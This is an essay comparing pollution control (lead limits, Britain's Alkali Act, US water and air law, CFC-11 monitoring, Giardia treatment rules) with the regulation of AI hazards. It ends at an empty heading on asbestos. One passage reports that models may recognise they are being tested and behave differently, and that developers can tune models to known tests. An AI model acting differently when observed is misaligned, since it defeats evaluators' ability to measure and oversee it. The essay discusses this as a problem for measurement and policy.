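# Regulating harms with no measurable concentration: lessons from pollution control for AI hazard

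## What does it mean for a harm to have a measurable concentration?

Pollution control uses law and engineering to limit the damage people do by releasing substances into air, water and soil. Much of it relies on measured amounts. A regulator names a substance, specifies how to measure it and sets a limit, such as a number of micrograms per cubic metre of air or grams per gallon of fuel. Governments that want to limit the dangers of advanced AI have no comparable amount to measure. They and the companies that build AI models use substitutes, such as the amount of computation used to train a model, its test scores, and reports of incidents after its release.

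How much regulators lose when a harm has no measurable concentration depends on what they use concentrations for. Lead is a convenient example because US agencies limit it at nearly every point between the refinery and the bloodstream.

### Lead, from the refinery to the blood

The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Guidelines for Human Exposure Assessment* (2019) describe the general sequence from source to illness. A source releases a substance, which travels through air, water, soil or food and sometimes changes chemically on the way. People's contact with the substance is called exposure, and its size depends on the concentration, what people are doing and how long the contact lasts. The amount that enters the body is the dose, and the part of the dose that reaches an organ or tissue starts the illness.

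US refiners began adding lead to gasoline in the 1920s to stop engines knocking. Gasoline was the main source of lead pollution for decades, so EPA limited the lead in it. *EPA's Lead Phasedown Action* (Wilson, 1985) describes a reduction in the limit from 1.1 grams per leaded gallon to 0.5 in July 1985, and a further reduction in January 1986, for a total cut of 90 percent.

The next quantity is the emission, which is what a source releases, measured at the source. EPA's *Overview of Lead (Pb) Air Quality in the United States* (2025) reports US lead emissions of over 200,000 tons in 1970, about 5,000 in 1990 and 611 in 2020. Aircraft burning leaded fuel accounted for 70 percent of the 2020 total. EPA's *Setting and Reviewing Standards to Control Lead (Pb) Pollution* lists the rules that apply to emissions, including national emission standards for hazardous air pollutants and permits for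 new sources.

Lead in the air does the same harm to people downwind whichever chimney it came from. Its ambient concentration is the amount from all sources per unit volume of surrounding air, and the US limit is 0.15 micrograms per cubic metre. To check whether a monitoring site meets the limit, analysts average its daily samples by month, average every three consecutive months, and take the highest of those three-month averages over three years. Seven sites were over the limit in 2022–2024.

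In workplaces, the limit applies to exposure. *Lead*, a standard from the federal workplace safety agency OSHA, allows an average of 50 micrograms per cubic metre of air over eight hours. For longer shifts, the limit is 400 divided by the hours worked, or 40 for a ten-hour shift. The standard also limits dose, measured as lead in the blood. An employer must take a worker off lead work if a blood test and a follow-up both show 60 micrograms or more per 100 grams of blood, or if recent tests average 50 or more and the latest is at least 40.

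Regulators can choose where to set the limit. Inspectors can check gasoline at a few refineries and protect everyone near a road, but a gasoline rule does nothing about smelters or old paint. A blood limit covers lead from any source, but it only detects lead that people have already absorbed. Measuring lead at several points between the source and the blood also lets people check one measurement against another. CDC, the US public health agency, found that mean blood lead fell from 15.8 to 10.0 micrograms per decilitre between 1976 and 1980, and the clearest environmental change in those years was the falling use of lead in gasoline. Much of the longer decline was a side effect of catalytic converters, which leaded fuel ruins. *Testing the Dose–Response Specification in Epidemiology* credits the drop in airborne lead largely to them. Carmakers had fitted them for other reasons, but researchers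 could see the large health benefit because lead is measurable in blood.

### What makes a concentration useful

First, a concentration gives a regulator a shared unit. A microgram of lead is the same amount at a smelter as in a schoolyard, so the EPA can hold both to one standard and rank them.

A unit of concentration is of little use without a repeatable way to measure it. For lead in air, EPA prescribes the design of the sampler and the laboratory analysis, so that two competent teams at one site should get about the same answer. OSHA requires an employer's method to be accurate to within 20 percent, at 95 percent confidence, for concentrations of 30 micrograms per cubic metre and above.

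Amounts of a single substance can also be added together. The 611 tons is a sum over thousands of sources, and EPA uses the term *aggregate exposure* for one person's combined contact with a single agent from all sources and routes. OSHA's formula adds exposure over time by capping concentration multiplied by hours at 400. For mixtures, EPA has a separate concept, *cumulative exposure*, which it reserves for agents that damage the body through the same or a similar sequence of events.

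Last, there is a known relation between dose and response. *Intelligence gain and social cost savings attributable to environmental lead exposure reduction*, a Belgian study, takes its relation from a 2005 analysis that pooled 1,333 children from seven cohorts. Each doubling of blood lead went with a loss of 1.88 IQ points:

IQ loss = 1.88 × log₂(new blood lead ÷ old blood lead)

Going from 2 to 4 micrograms per decilitre therefore does as much harm as going from 10 to 20, so each microgram does five times as much harm in the lower range. A regulator who has this curve can work out how much harm a tighter limit would prevent. Wilson's article included a forecast of this kind, that the gasoline rule would spare 172,000 children from health effects in 1986 alone.

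None of the four is perfect even for lead. EPA cannot monitor every source directly, so its emissions inventory relies partly on assumptions and extrapolation. Some official numbers are not based on a dose–response relation. CDC's current reference value for children's blood lead, 3.5 micrograms per decilitre, is the level that 97.5 percent of young US children fall below. *Childhood Lead‐Exposure Prevention Through Predictive Mapping of At‐Risk Housing Nationwide* points out that a child below this level may still have been harmed.

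### Some terms

An *indicator* is a quantity that represents some condition and has a stated measuring procedure. The legal indicator for airborne lead is the lead in total suspended particulates, which is narrower than "lead in the air" and depends on which particles the sampler collects. A *proxy* is a quantity people measure in place of one that is harder to measure. For example, doctors use a single blood test to judge months of exposure to lead. An indicator becomes a *target* when someone has to reach a given value of it, as when a county with a smelter has to meet a limit of 0.15 micrograms of lead per cubic metre.

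*Drift* is a change over time in how well a proxy tracks the harm it stands for. Traffic would have been a fair proxy for airborne lead in 1970, but it would be a bad one today because highway fuel no longer contains lead. This drift didn't require anyone to cheat. The *detection limit* is the smallest amount that a method can distinguish from zero. EPA's lead data include some slightly negative concentrations, which are physically impossible. The agency keeps them, down to minus the detection limit, because instrument readings vary around zero when there is almost no lead to measure.

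### The matching chain for AI

A *hazard* is something that can cause damage, and *harm* is the damage that occurs. An AI system has its own chain of steps leading from hazard to harm.

| Link | What it covers | What people can measure there |
|---|---|---|
| Training inputs | Computation and data that go into a model | Arithmetic operations, size of the data |
| Capability | What the model can do | Scores on test tasks |
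| Propensity | How often it does it under given conditions | Rate of a behaviour in staged tests |
| Deployment | Who can use it, with which tools and safeguards | Users, permissions |
| Exposure | People's contact with its outputs and actions | Hours of use, people reached |
| Harm | Damage that occurs | Deaths, money lost, reported incidents |

The comparison with lead is loose, partly because lead has no propensity. Writers on AI risk also differ slightly on what they treat as the hazard. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) treats capabilities as the hazard where possible, but acknowledges that this choice is partly subjective. The glossary of *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) allows the hazard to be a "capability, property, or tendency". Its term for the measurements in the right-hand column is *key risk indicators*,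 which it defines as indirect evidence for risk.

Capability test scores are indirect measures of harm because many other factors affect whether a capability leads to damage. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) treats capabilities as sources of risk, and the risk itself as arising from the interaction between the model, the people who misuse it and the weaknesses of their targets. In cyberattacks, for example, a model can raise the odds that one step succeeds, let an attacker try more often, enable novices to attack for the first time, or coordinate the stages. The mix of these effects varies with the kind of attack, so the same test score can correspond to quite different amounts of damage.

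### Where the four properties fail

AI harms have no shared unit, chiefly because one model can cause many unrelated harms. The same system can write a swindler's letters and find holes in a hospital's software. Lead also does several kinds of damage, including to children's intelligence and adults' blood pressure, but all of them depend on the amount of lead in the body. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) represents an AI system by five variables: capability, autonomy, external access, persistence and strategic competence. In the paper's words, scoring each from 0 to 1 would give "a schematic normalization, not a shared empirical scale", so an autonomy of 0.6 would not be equivalent to a capability of 0.6. Legislators do have units for what goes into a model and for the damage that results. The EU AI Act sets a threshold of 10²⁵ arithmetic operations used in training, which doesn't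 measure the damage a model can do. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, defines catastrophic risk by events that cause more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, which avoids setting an exchange rate between deaths and dollars.

Measurements are harder to repeat when people and models react to being measured. Lead dust behaves the same whether or not a sampler is running, though a factory owner may tamper with the monitor. A model may recognize that it is probably being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and act differently than it would in use. Developers can also tune a model to a known test. Jackson and colleagues report both worries from a workshop of 22 experts, who also complained that evaluators have no standard format for reporting results, which makes scores from different companies hard to compare.

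The increases in risk from helping with different steps of an attack also do not add. Suppose an attack has two independent steps, each with a 10 percent chance of success, so that the whole attack works 1 percent of the time. An AI model that raises either step alone to 50 percent brings the total to 5 percent, a gain of four percentage points. Raising both steps to 50 percent brings the total to 25 percent, a gain of 24 points. Real cases are more complicated because the steps are seldom independent. A risk model with five parameters has ten pairs that might be correlated, and one with ten parameters has forty-five. Most current risk models assume independence, which Jackson and colleagues consider rarely justified.

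The missing dose–response relation is probably the hardest to repair. Severe harms are rare or have not yet happened, so there is too little data to fit a curve. Risk modelers turn to expert judgment instead, but experts do poorly without some data to calibrate on. The comparison group is also disappearing. Measuring how much AI adds to cyberattacks requires a comparison with attacks made without AI, and these will become rarer as attackers use AI routinely.

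### Harms to count and harms to prevent

These failures affect some kinds of harm more than others. Fraud losses are measured in dollars, so victims and banks can total them afterward, and a regulator can compare this year with last year and tighten the rules. But the losses are hard to attribute to AI, because a record of a theft rarely shows whether a model helped. *Exploring known unknowns in the AI regulatory landscape*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests using rates such as incidents per hour of user exposure, which would make the treatment of such harms a little more like OSHA's treatment of lead. The post finds no standard metric in use for whether an AI rule reduces harm.

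An AI-assisted biological attack is different, because the first data point would be an attack that regulators had failed to prevent. Nuclear engineers faced a similar problem. In 1975 the US government's Reactor Safety Study estimated the probability of catastrophic reactor accidents by breaking them down into smaller failures, assigning each a probability and combining the results. This method works if engineers can list in advance the ways a reactor can fail. Jackson and colleagues doubt that anyone can make such a list for general-purpose AI, which people use in open-ended settings.

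Slow harms fall between the two because they become countable only after decades. Around 1961, toxicologists at the chemical company DuPont linked low doses of PFAS, long-lasting compounds now called forever chemicals, to enlarged livers in rats. The company suppressed the evidence, and public science took decades to catch up.

The Institute for Law & AI's *Mapping AI Policy* (2026) treats the choice between preventing harms and responding to them as a basic design question. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) warns that too high a standard of evidence leads to systematic neglect of certain risks, and cites the debates over tobacco around 1965 and fossil fuels around 1985. Those harms were measurable, but when a harm must never happen even once, requiring data on outcomes before regulating amounts to deciding not to regulate.

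### Who has compared AI with pollutants

Earlier work has also looked to pollution and chemical regulation for lessons about AI. *Can the regulation of hazardous substances help us think about regulation* (2020) started from the EU's chemicals law, which requires companies to register hazardous substances that they make or import in large amounts, and used it only as a thought experiment for AI. Anderson-Samways, Delaney and colleagues (2024), in *AI-relevant regulatory precedents*, searched all US federal agencies for useful case studies and included EPA among them. The Center for Humane Technology's *Forever Chemicals, Forever Consequences*, a podcast with the PFAS lawyer Rob Bilott, warns about harms that are slow and hard to see.

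*What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* describes how, by the early 1980s, US agencies were drawing very different risk estimates from the same studies because they made different assumptions about low doses. In response, a 1983 National Research Council report known as the Red Book separated the question of how large a risk is from the question of what to do about it. The essay argues for the same separation for AI, but predicts that disputes over measurement will continue anyway. It also says the analogy is limited because the set of chemicals is reasonably finite, while AI models keep multiplying and a minor change to one can alter how safe it is.

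*What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (Christoph, 2026) proposes tradable permits for computing power. Data centres already meter and bill it, so a regulator could cap the total for high-stakes training runs much as the EU caps carbon emissions. That would provide a shared unit, a repeatable way to measure it, and amounts that can be added together. Christoph concedes that "compute is not harm," so the scheme multiplies each developer's permit requirement by a risk factor drawn from independent evaluations. That factor, which has no unit, has to account for everything about danger that computing power doesn't measure.

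## Did pollution control have to wait for ambient monitoring?

The US limit on lead in the air depends on samplers at monitoring sites. If governments could have done little about polluted air or water before they could measure the pollution, that would be bad news for AI policy, because nobody can sample the surroundings for AI hazard.

Pollution control did not always have to wait for ambient monitoring. Britain reduced two kinds of air pollution with rules that did not refer to ambient levels, while the United States had ambient standards for its rivers for seven years and achieved little with them. Ambient measurements mattered much more in US air policy after 1970 and in the protection of the ozone layer, though they were used differently in each.

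### Acid gas and smoke in Britain

Alkali makers in Victorian Britain supplied soda to the soap, glass and textile industries. They used the Leblanc process, whose first stage, treating salt with sulphuric acid, gives off hydrochloric acid gas. The gas blighted vegetation for miles around towns such as St Helens, near Liverpool. In 1836 the manufacturer William Gossage invented a tower that condensed almost all of the gas. But serious lobbying for a law began only when large landowners saw their woodlands damaged and their land lose value, according to the Environmental Chemistry Group's *150th anniversary of the establishment of the Alkali Inspectorate*. Parliament passed the Alkali Act in 1863, 27 years after Gossage's invention, so the delay wasn't due to the lack of a way to control the gas.

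The Act required every Leblanc works to condense at least 95 percent of its acid gas, and a new inspectorate under the chemist Robert Angus Smith checked that they did. A chemist can calculate how much gas a given quantity of salt will produce, so an inspector only had to measure how much was still escaping from the works. Nobody needed to know how much acid was in the air over a farmer's field. Because the limit was a percentage, it did not cap total emissions, and a manufacturer who doubled production could release twice as much gas and still comply.

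Inspectors under the Alkali Act never had to trace damage to a particular works, but courts in the same years disagreed over whether plaintiffs had to. Hawes (1995), in *The Control of Alkali Pollution in St. Helens, 1862–1890*, describes a farmer, William Ratcliffe, who won £11 from a copper smelter in January 1863 for ruined crops. Polluters had long escaped such claims by arguing that nobody could separate one firm's damage from its neighbours'. The judge in Ratcliffe's case rejected this argument and held that even if fifty firms were to blame, a victim could sue any one of them for the full sum and leave that firm to recover the money from the rest. Landowners began filing writs, but higher courts then overturned the principle and held that a company was liable only for damage that a plaintiff could show came from its own works.

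The Environment & Society Portal's *England passes first Alkali Acts* credits the 1863 Act and its 1874 successor with significantly reducing escapes of acid gas, despite loopholes. Hawes agrees that the inspectors eventually got the gas under control, but he reports that manufacturers turned some of the condensed acid into bleaching powder and poured much of the rest into the Sankey Brook. There it mixed with drainage from heaps of sulphur-rich waste and produced hydrogen sulphide, which people could smell up to eight miles away. In 1877 the manufacturers agreed to stop draining acid into the brook, but by 1880 the town's tests showed that the volume had returned to its old level. An 1881 law made it an offence to let the two wastes mix, but inspectors struggled to work out whose waste was draining from enormous heaps that were decades old.

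Pollution in St Helens was much lower by 1890, though Hawes thinks an important cause was the decline of the Leblanc trade, since a rival process was putting the local firms out of business. Ambient monitoring would not have helped much with the brook, because everyone already knew that it stank. The inspectors lacked a limit on liquid waste that they could enforce against a particular firm, like the one they had for the gas.

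Britain's Clean Air Act of 1956 is a less clear case, because ambient measurements existed by then. In December 1952 a windless fog trapped coal smoke over London for five days. The government put the extra deaths at about 4,000, and later researchers have argued for as many as 12,000. Several sites in London were already recording smoke and sulphur dioxide every day, so doctors could compare the readings with the death registers. But Parliament set no concentration limits in the Act. It banned dark smoke from chimneys, with some exemptions. Inspectors judged darkness by comparing the smoke with the Ringelmann chart, a card printed with grids of black lines that look grey from a distance, and shade 2 or darker was an offence. Local councils could also declare smoke control areas, where households had to switch to authorized fuels such as coke, with grants towards converting their fireplaces.

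Smoke in British cities fell steeply over the next two decades, but it is hard to say how much the Act contributed. Smoke was already falling before 1956, as people replaced open coal fires with gas and electricity. A coordinated national survey of smoke and sulphur dioxide began only in 1961, so many towns have no good record from before the Act. The chart was also no use for controlling sulphur dioxide, which is colourless.

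### US rivers, 1965 to 1972

Congress tried the opposite approach with water. A 1948 law had allowed the federal government to sue over pollution of interstate waters, and the Water Quality Act of 1965 added ambient standards, which specified how much pollution was acceptable in a given stretch of water. The states were to write the standards and plans for meeting them. The standards were meant to guide polluters' behaviour and to trigger legal action if breached.

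In *Environmental Protection Agency v. California ex rel. State Water Resources Control Board* (1976), a case about whether federal installations needed state permits, the U.S. Supreme Court explained why regulating through water quality standards "proved ineffective". The standards concerned "the tolerable effects rather than the preventable causes" of pollution, state and federal governments awkwardly shared the job of writing them, and the enforcement procedures were cumbersome. Together these problems made it very hard to turn a standard for a river into a rule for any one polluter.

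Suppose ten factories discharge into a river that then fails its standard. Each owner can correctly point out that the river would still fail if that one factory closed, and that it would pass if the other nine cut back. The standard applies to the sum of the ten discharges and doesn't determine each factory's share of the excess. Better instruments in the river would have measured the sum more accurately, but they wouldn't have shown how to divide it. An official needed information about each factory's discharge and a rule for dividing up the reductions, and the 1965 Act provided neither in a usable form.

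Only some states had built their own permit systems. To strengthen enforcement, federal officials revived the Refuse Act of 1899, which forbade discharging anything into the nation's navigable waters without a federal permit. The U.S. Supreme Court acknowledged that this helped, but officials applied the act only to industry, two federal agencies shared the authority, and some dischargers needed a state permit as well. The permits were also still designed to meet the river standard, so officials did not require each polluter to minimize its discharge.

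In 1971 a Senate committee concluded that the federal program "has been inadequate in every vital aspect". The law that Congress passed the next year, now known as the Clean Water Act, made two main changes:

- It set limits on what comes out of each pipe or other "point source", expressed as quantities, rates or concentrations. Regulators derived these from what treatment technology could achieve. Industrial dischargers had to match the best practicable technology by July 1977 and the best available technology that was economically achievable by July 1983.
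- It prohibited any discharge of a pollutant without a permit. The permit converts the general limits into one discharger's own obligations and timetable, and regulators can enforce it directly.

An inspector could now compare a factory's discharge with its permit. In the Court's words, this made it unnecessary "to work backward from an overpolluted body of water" to find who was responsible. Congress kept the river standards as a supplement. If every factory on a river meets its technology-based limit and the water is still too dirty, regulators can tighten the limits further. Ambient measurements therefore still have a legal consequence, but regulators have to translate them into new discharge limits.

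The question returned in 2019, when regulators added two conditions to the permit for a San Francisco sewage plant. One banned any discharge that contributed to a breach of the standards for the receiving water. The U.S. Supreme Court's *City and County of San Francisco, California v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2025) struck down both conditions by five votes to four. The majority reasoned that Congress had deliberately dropped liability based on the quality of the receiving water in 1972. It added that a city could follow every specific instruction in its permit and still face ruinous penalties if the water fell below standard, and that the law gave no method for dividing the blame among dozens of dischargers sharing one body of water.

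EPA replied that this plant was the only discharger into that part of the Pacific. The majority answered that the statute's meaning could not depend on the number of dischargers. That may be right legally, but EPA's point about measurement is good, because when there is only one source, an ambient reading can be traced to it. The four dissenters on this issue also read the history differently, seeing the 1972 reform as a response to the old system's burden on the government rather than its unfairness to polluters.

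Rivers got cleaner after 1972. Keiser and Shapiro (2017), in *Consequences of the Clean Water Act and the Demand for Water Quality*, assembled 50 million pollution readings from 240,000 monitoring sites and found that the share of US waters safe for fishing rose by 12 percentage points between 1972 and 2001, though more than half of stream and river miles still violated pollution standards. They could attribute part of the improvement to federal grants to city sewage plants. Making one mile of river fishable for a year took about $1.5 million in grants, and the grants cost more than the resulting rise in house prices. They could work this out only because people kept measuring the rivers after river standards stopped being the main means of enforcement.

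### US air standards after 1970

US air law had the same trouble at first. A 1967 law required states to adopt ambient air standards and plans for achieving them, but there were no national standards, and federal officials could only encourage states to enforce their own (Garrett and Winner 1992, *History and Structure of the Clean Air Act*). By 1970 the country had ambient standards for both air and water and was dissatisfied with both.

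Congress fixed the air law by keeping ambient standards at its centre and adding ways to enforce them. The Clean Air Act Amendments of 1970 directed the new EPA to set national limits on common pollutants in the air. Each state then had to write a plan to bring its air within those limits, including emission limits for individual sources. If a state failed to do so, EPA could impose its own plan.

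This largely avoids the problem of the ten factories. State officials use an emissions inventory and computer models to predict whether the air will meet the standard, and they can choose any mix of reductions that would be enough. For example, a state may put most of the burden on power plants because they can cut emissions most cheaply, without having to prove that power plants caused a particular bad reading. The ambient monitor shows that a place has failed to meet the standard, and the state government has to decide who will cut emissions.

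The timetable was far too ambitious. The original deadline was 1975, or 1977 in some cases. Congress moved it to 1982, with extensions to 1987, and in 1990 set dates ranging from 1993 to 2010, the last for Los Angeles. Meanwhile, after 1977, existing large plants in areas that missed the standard, called nonattainment areas, had to install reasonably available controls. Anyone building a new large plant there had to meet the lowest achievable emission rate and arrange offsetting cuts elsewhere in the area.

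National trends cannot show whether the ambient standards helped, because the 1970 law also limited car exhaust and set technology requirements for new plants nationwide. Comparing areas that met the ambient standards (attainment) with areas that did not (nonattainment) is more informative, because the car limits applied to both. A larger improvement in nonattainment areas is evidence that the ambient standards had an additional effect.

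Kenneth Chay and Michael Greenstone used this comparison in *Air Quality, Infant Mortality, and the Clean Air Act of 1970* (2003). They sorted counties by whether their airborne particulates had exceeded the federal ceiling, then compared changes in pollution and infant deaths between 1971 and 1972, the first year the law was in force. Both fell more in the counties over the ceiling. Using only the part of the pollution change associated with a county's regulatory status, they estimated that a 1 percent fall in particulates reduced infant mortality by about 0.5 percent. This implied roughly 1,300 fewer infant deaths in 1972. Most of the reduction was in deaths during the first month of life, which suggests that exposure before birth mattered.

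The design would give a biased estimate if infant mortality in dirtier counties was going to fall faster anyway, for instance because their hospitals were improving more quickly. Adam Isen, Maya Rossin-Slater and Reed Walker studied longer-term effects in *Every Breath You Take—Every Dollar You'll Make* (2017). They compared children born just before and just after the law took effect, in counties that it forced to clean up and counties that it didn't. Particulates fell by about 10 percent more in the regulated counties. A reduction of about that size in the year of birth was associated with earnings around 1 percent higher at about age 30.

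These results are the best evidence that monitoring moved policy forward. The same ceiling applied everywhere, and a monitor reading above it exposed a county's industry to stricter rules. But the reading worked by triggering emission limits on individual plants. The 1967 law and the 1965 rivers law also had ambient standards, but their means of turning a violation into limits on individual plants were weak or missing.

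### The Montreal Protocol and unreported CFC-11

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 protects the ozone layer by limiting the production and consumption of chemicals that destroy it, the best known of which are chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). CFCs last for decades and mix throughout the atmosphere, so the concentration over a country is a poor guide to its emissions. Comparatively few factories make them. Governments agreed to restrict production and report their figures to the United Nations, and by 2010 they had officially ended all CFC production for uses in which the gas escapes into the air.

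Scientists had been measuring CFCs in the atmosphere regularly since the 1970s, and they continued. In 2018 Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, reported that something was wrong with the figures for CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam. They inferred emissions from a balance:

emissions = amount destroyed in the year + change in the amount in the air

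The main calculation uses an average lifetime of about 57.5 years for CFC-11, so about 1.7 percent of it breaks down each year. With no emissions, the concentration would fall at that rate. Between 2002 and 2012 it fell by 0.85 percent a year, so emissions, mostly leaks from old foam, were replacing about half of what broke down. By 2015–2017 it was falling by only 0.4 percent a year, so emissions were replacing about three quarters. A fuller version of the calculation gave average emissions of 54 gigagrams (thousand tonnes) a year for 2002–2012 and 67 for 2014–2016, an increase of 13 ± 5 gigagrams a year while reported production was close to zero.

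A change in the winds of the upper atmosphere, where sunlight breaks the gas down, could have produced a similar slowdown. Three-dimensional simulations suggested that this might account for up to half of the apparent increase. Two other observations pointed to new emissions. Most CFC-11 comes from the Northern Hemisphere, and the difference in concentration between the hemispheres had grown by 50 percent. At the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii, the concentrations of two industrial gases that eastern Asia emits in large amounts had risen and fallen together every autumn since 2009, and after 2012 CFC-11 began to rise and fall with them.

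Montzka and colleagues concluded that someone was making CFC-11 and not reporting it. Demolition crews might instead have been breaking up old foam faster, but leaks from existing foam and equipment would have had to double as a fraction of the stock over fifteen years, which the team judged improbable. Accidental production in other chemical processes would probably be small.

Stations in Hawaii and other remote places could not identify the source more closely than that. Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, used much nearer stations, at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan. They combined frequent readings with models of how air had travelled to each station, and estimated that emissions from eastern mainland China were 7.0 ± 3.0 gigagrams a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012. The increase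 came mainly from around Shandong and Hebei provinces and accounted for at least 40 to 60 percent of the global rise. Nobody has found where the rest came from, partly because many regions have no station close enough.

China inspected its factories in 2018 and 2019 and announced stricter enforcement. The inspectors found only small amounts of illegal production, far less than the atmospheric estimates implied. Yet global CFC-11 emissions fell by 18 ± 6 gigagrams between 2018 and 2019, to about 52 gigagrams, close to their level before the rise. Emissions from eastern China also returned to their earlier level. The drop came before the pandemic, so an economic shutdown cannot explain it. The publicity and the enforcement that followed probably caused it, although the atmospheric record cannot show which factories stopped or why. Foam made during those years probably holds between 90 and 725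 gigagrams of additional CFC-11, which will leak out slowly. If emissions stay down, the effect on the ozone layer should be limited.

Without the monitoring network, the treaty's own records would have shown a complete success. But monitoring was slow and rather coarse. Emissions began to rise around 2013, but the finding did not appear until 2018. With an uncertainty of 5 gigagrams a year, monitoring would probably have missed illegal production a third as large as the amount it detected.

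Atmospheric monitoring also cannot distinguish legal emissions from illegal ones by itself, because the Montreal Protocol lets companies make CFCs and related chemicals as raw material for other products. *Bayesian modeling of HFC production pipeline suggests growth in unreported CFC by-product* (2024) argues for continually comparing reported figures with atmospheric observations, which first requires a careful estimate of emissions from permitted sources. For example, *CCl4 emissions in eastern China during 2021–2022* (2024) used about 12,000 air samples from two sites to estimate emissions of carbon tetrachloride, another ozone-depleting chemical, at 7.6 ± 1.7 gigagrams a year, more than a decade after governments phased out the uses that release it. Companies may still use it as a raw material, so the estimate justifies an investigation but does not establish a breach.

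### Three uses of monitoring

Ambient monitoring has several uses, each with different measurement requirements. Separating these uses resolves much of the disagreement between these cases.

*Setting a goal* requires a quantity that tracks the harm well enough for a government to name an acceptable level, but it doesn't require knowing where the pollution came from. The US air standards set goals this way, and the river standards still do. Such a goal is useful but optional. Parliament never decided how much acid gas or smoke was acceptable in the air, and it didn't have to, because nearly any reduction was an improvement and the means of achieving one were available. A government needs a numerical goal more once the cheap reductions are finished and it has to decide when to stop.

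*Assigning responsibility* requires tracing the total back to the people who contributed to it, and ambient monitoring has its worst record here. It failed in the St Helens courts and on American rivers. With CFC-11, it traced emissions to two provinces but not to a particular factory, helped by downwind stations and the gas's lack of natural sources. Legislators have mostly given up on using it this way and put limits on the source, where it is already clear who is responsible for a breach.

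*Checking that other controls work* requires a long, consistent record that begins before the controls take effect, and a good prediction of what that record should look like if everyone is complying. Scientists expected the decline in CFC-11 to speed up after 2002 as old foam ran out. When it did not, they had no way to tell whether someone was cheating or their estimate of the foam was wrong. A government can restrict a source without any ambient data, as Britain did in 1863. But if it starts measuring only after the rule is in force, as most British towns did with smoke, it may never learn how much the rule achieved.

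## What can a rule control when the harm cannot be measured?

The limits on alkali works and factory outfalls relied on measuring what came out. Sometimes regulators can't measure a release, or they can measure it but can't defensibly say how much is safe. For these cases, US law allows regulators to prescribe a treatment process, a work practice, an equipment standard or a planning exercise, or to set the limit at the smallest amount an instrument can detect. These substitutes differ in when regulators can use them and in what an inspector has to prove.

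### Disinfecting water without counting parasites

Giardia is an intestinal parasite that spreads through water as tough microscopic cysts. A few cysts can make someone ill, so a water company would have to search very large samples every day to show that its water was safe.

Under the U.S. Code's *National drinking water regulations*, EPA normally sets a maximum level for a contaminant. It first chooses a goal at which nobody would suffer any known or expected harm, with a margin of safety. It then sets the enforceable limit as close to that goal as the best available treatment can get, taking cost into account. But if EPA finds it "not economically or technologically feasible to ascertain the level of the contaminant", it may instead require a treatment technique, which is a process that water systems must follow or a level of performance they must meet. EPA's *Reviewing Treatment Methods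 for Six-Year Review of Drinking Water Standards* lists eleven contaminants and indicators that the agency regulates this way, most of them related to microbes.

The Giardia rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Filtration and Disinfection* (1989), requires systems that use rivers, lakes or similar sources to remove or kill at least 99.9 percent of the cysts before the water reaches its first customer. Operators never count the cysts. At a plant that doesn't filter its water, they calculate every day whether the disinfection was strong enough. They multiply the chlorine concentration, in milligrams per litre, by the number of minutes the chlorine is in contact with the water, and divide the product by a value from EPA's tables:

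inactivation ratio = (chlorine concentration × contact time) ÷ table value

A ratio of 1.0 or more counts as killing 99.9 percent. The table value depends on temperature, acidity and chlorine concentration. With 1.0 milligram of chlorine per litre and a neutral pH of 7.0, the value is 112 at 10 °C and rises to 210 at 0.5 °C, because chlorine works more slowly in the cold.

Suppose a plant holds its water for 120 minutes at that chlorine level. At 10 °C the ratio is 120 ÷ 112, or 1.07, and the plant passes. In near-freezing water the same treatment gives 120 ÷ 210, or 0.57, and the plant fails. The share of cysts that survive is roughly 10^(−3 × ratio), so about 19 cysts in 1,000 would survive instead of one. The operator could fix this by raising the chlorine to 2.0 milligrams per litre, because the product would then be 240 and the table requires 236.

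Operators take the measurements at the hour of peak flow, when water passes through the plant fastest and the chlorine has the least time to work. A plant may fall short on one day a month, but a second day is a violation. An inspector can prove the violation from the plant's own records of temperature, acidity, chlorine and flow, without finding a cyst or a sick customer.

Like the Alkali Act's 95 percent, this limit is a percentage, so dirtier source water leaves more cysts in the finished water. The rule partly compensates by letting a plant go without filters only if its source water is fairly clean, judged by coliform bacteria counts and cloudiness. The plant must also control activities in its watershed and pass a yearly inspection. The rule covers outcomes too, so an unfiltered system is in violation if investigators trace a disease outbreak to it, regardless of its chlorine records.

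The method works because researchers could measure how many cysts survive exposure to chlorine in a laboratory, which operators cannot do at the plant. Chlorine and cysts behave in much the same way in a reservoir tank, so regulators can apply the laboratory results there. A treatment technique needs this kind of relation between process and effect, and someone has to establish it before regulators write the rule.

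### Lead in tap water, which anyone can measure

Lead is unusual on EPA's list because a laboratory can easily measure it in tap water. EPA's 1991 rule nevertheless set no maximum level for lead at the tap. Large water systems had to treat their water to make it less corrosive to pipes. Smaller systems had to do so only if samples exceeded an "action level". Systems also had to replace some of the lead pipes under their control each year.

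The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued. It argued that the law required a maximum level for lead because measuring lead was feasible in the ordinary sense, meaning physically possible at a reasonable cost. EPA didn't dispute that measuring lead was possible, but it read "feasible" as "capable of being accomplished in a manner consistent with the Act". It warned that suppliers trying to meet a lead limit might treat the water so aggressively that other contaminants rose.

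In *American Water Works Ass'n v. EPA* (1994), the D.C. Circuit sided with the agency. Most lead gets into water from pipes and fittings, many of which belong to customers. The court reasoned that Congress meant a maximum level to measure both the quality of the water and the supplier's efforts, and that no single sampling point could do both for lead. A sample taken where the pipe enters a customer's property would reflect the supplier's efforts but miss lead from the customer's own plumbing, while a sample from the kitchen tap would include that lead but hold the supplier responsible for it.

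This stretches the word "feasible" a long way. But the judges had identified a real difficulty, much like the one with ten factories on a river, because a good measurement of the total does not show who should fix the problem. In a later case Earthjustice, an environmental law organization, argued that EPA's old reasons for having no maximum level no longer applied and that variation between samples did not prevent EPA from setting one. On the other side, in a dispute over pipe replacement, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) argued that having access to a pipe is not the same as controlling it, and that a requirement is not feasible if the industry as a whole cannot meet it in time.

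### Asbestos and the meaning of "emission standard"

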